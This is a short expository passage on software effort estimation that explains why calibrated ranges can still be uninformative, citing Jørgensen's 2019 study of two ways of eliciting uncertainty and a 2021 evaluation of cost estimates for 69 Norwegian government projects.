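Software estimators seldom state a full distribution, but many can give a range. Jørgensen's 2019 paper therefore adds a second rule, to check whether ranges are informative as well as calibrated. Ranges are calibrated if, for example, 90% ranges contain the actual effort 90% of the time. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. If nine in ten past projects took less than 1,000 hours, an estimator who knows nothing about the new projects can give 1,000 hours as the 90% limit for each one and be right nine times in ten.

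Jørgensen tested two ways of asking about uncertainty with the 28 professionals and thirty maintenance tasks mentioned earlier. One group gave 90% ranges directly, and these contained the actual effort only 66% of the time. The other group stated how likely the effort was to fall between half and double their estimate. Jørgensen converted their answers into 90% ranges, assuming log-normal effort, and these contained the actual effort 88% of the time. The converted ranges were wider, but their average CRPS was better, at 3.92 against 4.28. The ranges were not generally wider for the tasks with larger errors in either group.

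*Evaluation of Probabilistic Project Cost Estimates* (2021) found the same weakness in estimates for 69 large Norwegian government projects. The median cost estimates were quite accurate and the ranges reasonably well calibrated, but the width of a range did not indicate which projects had more uncertain costs.
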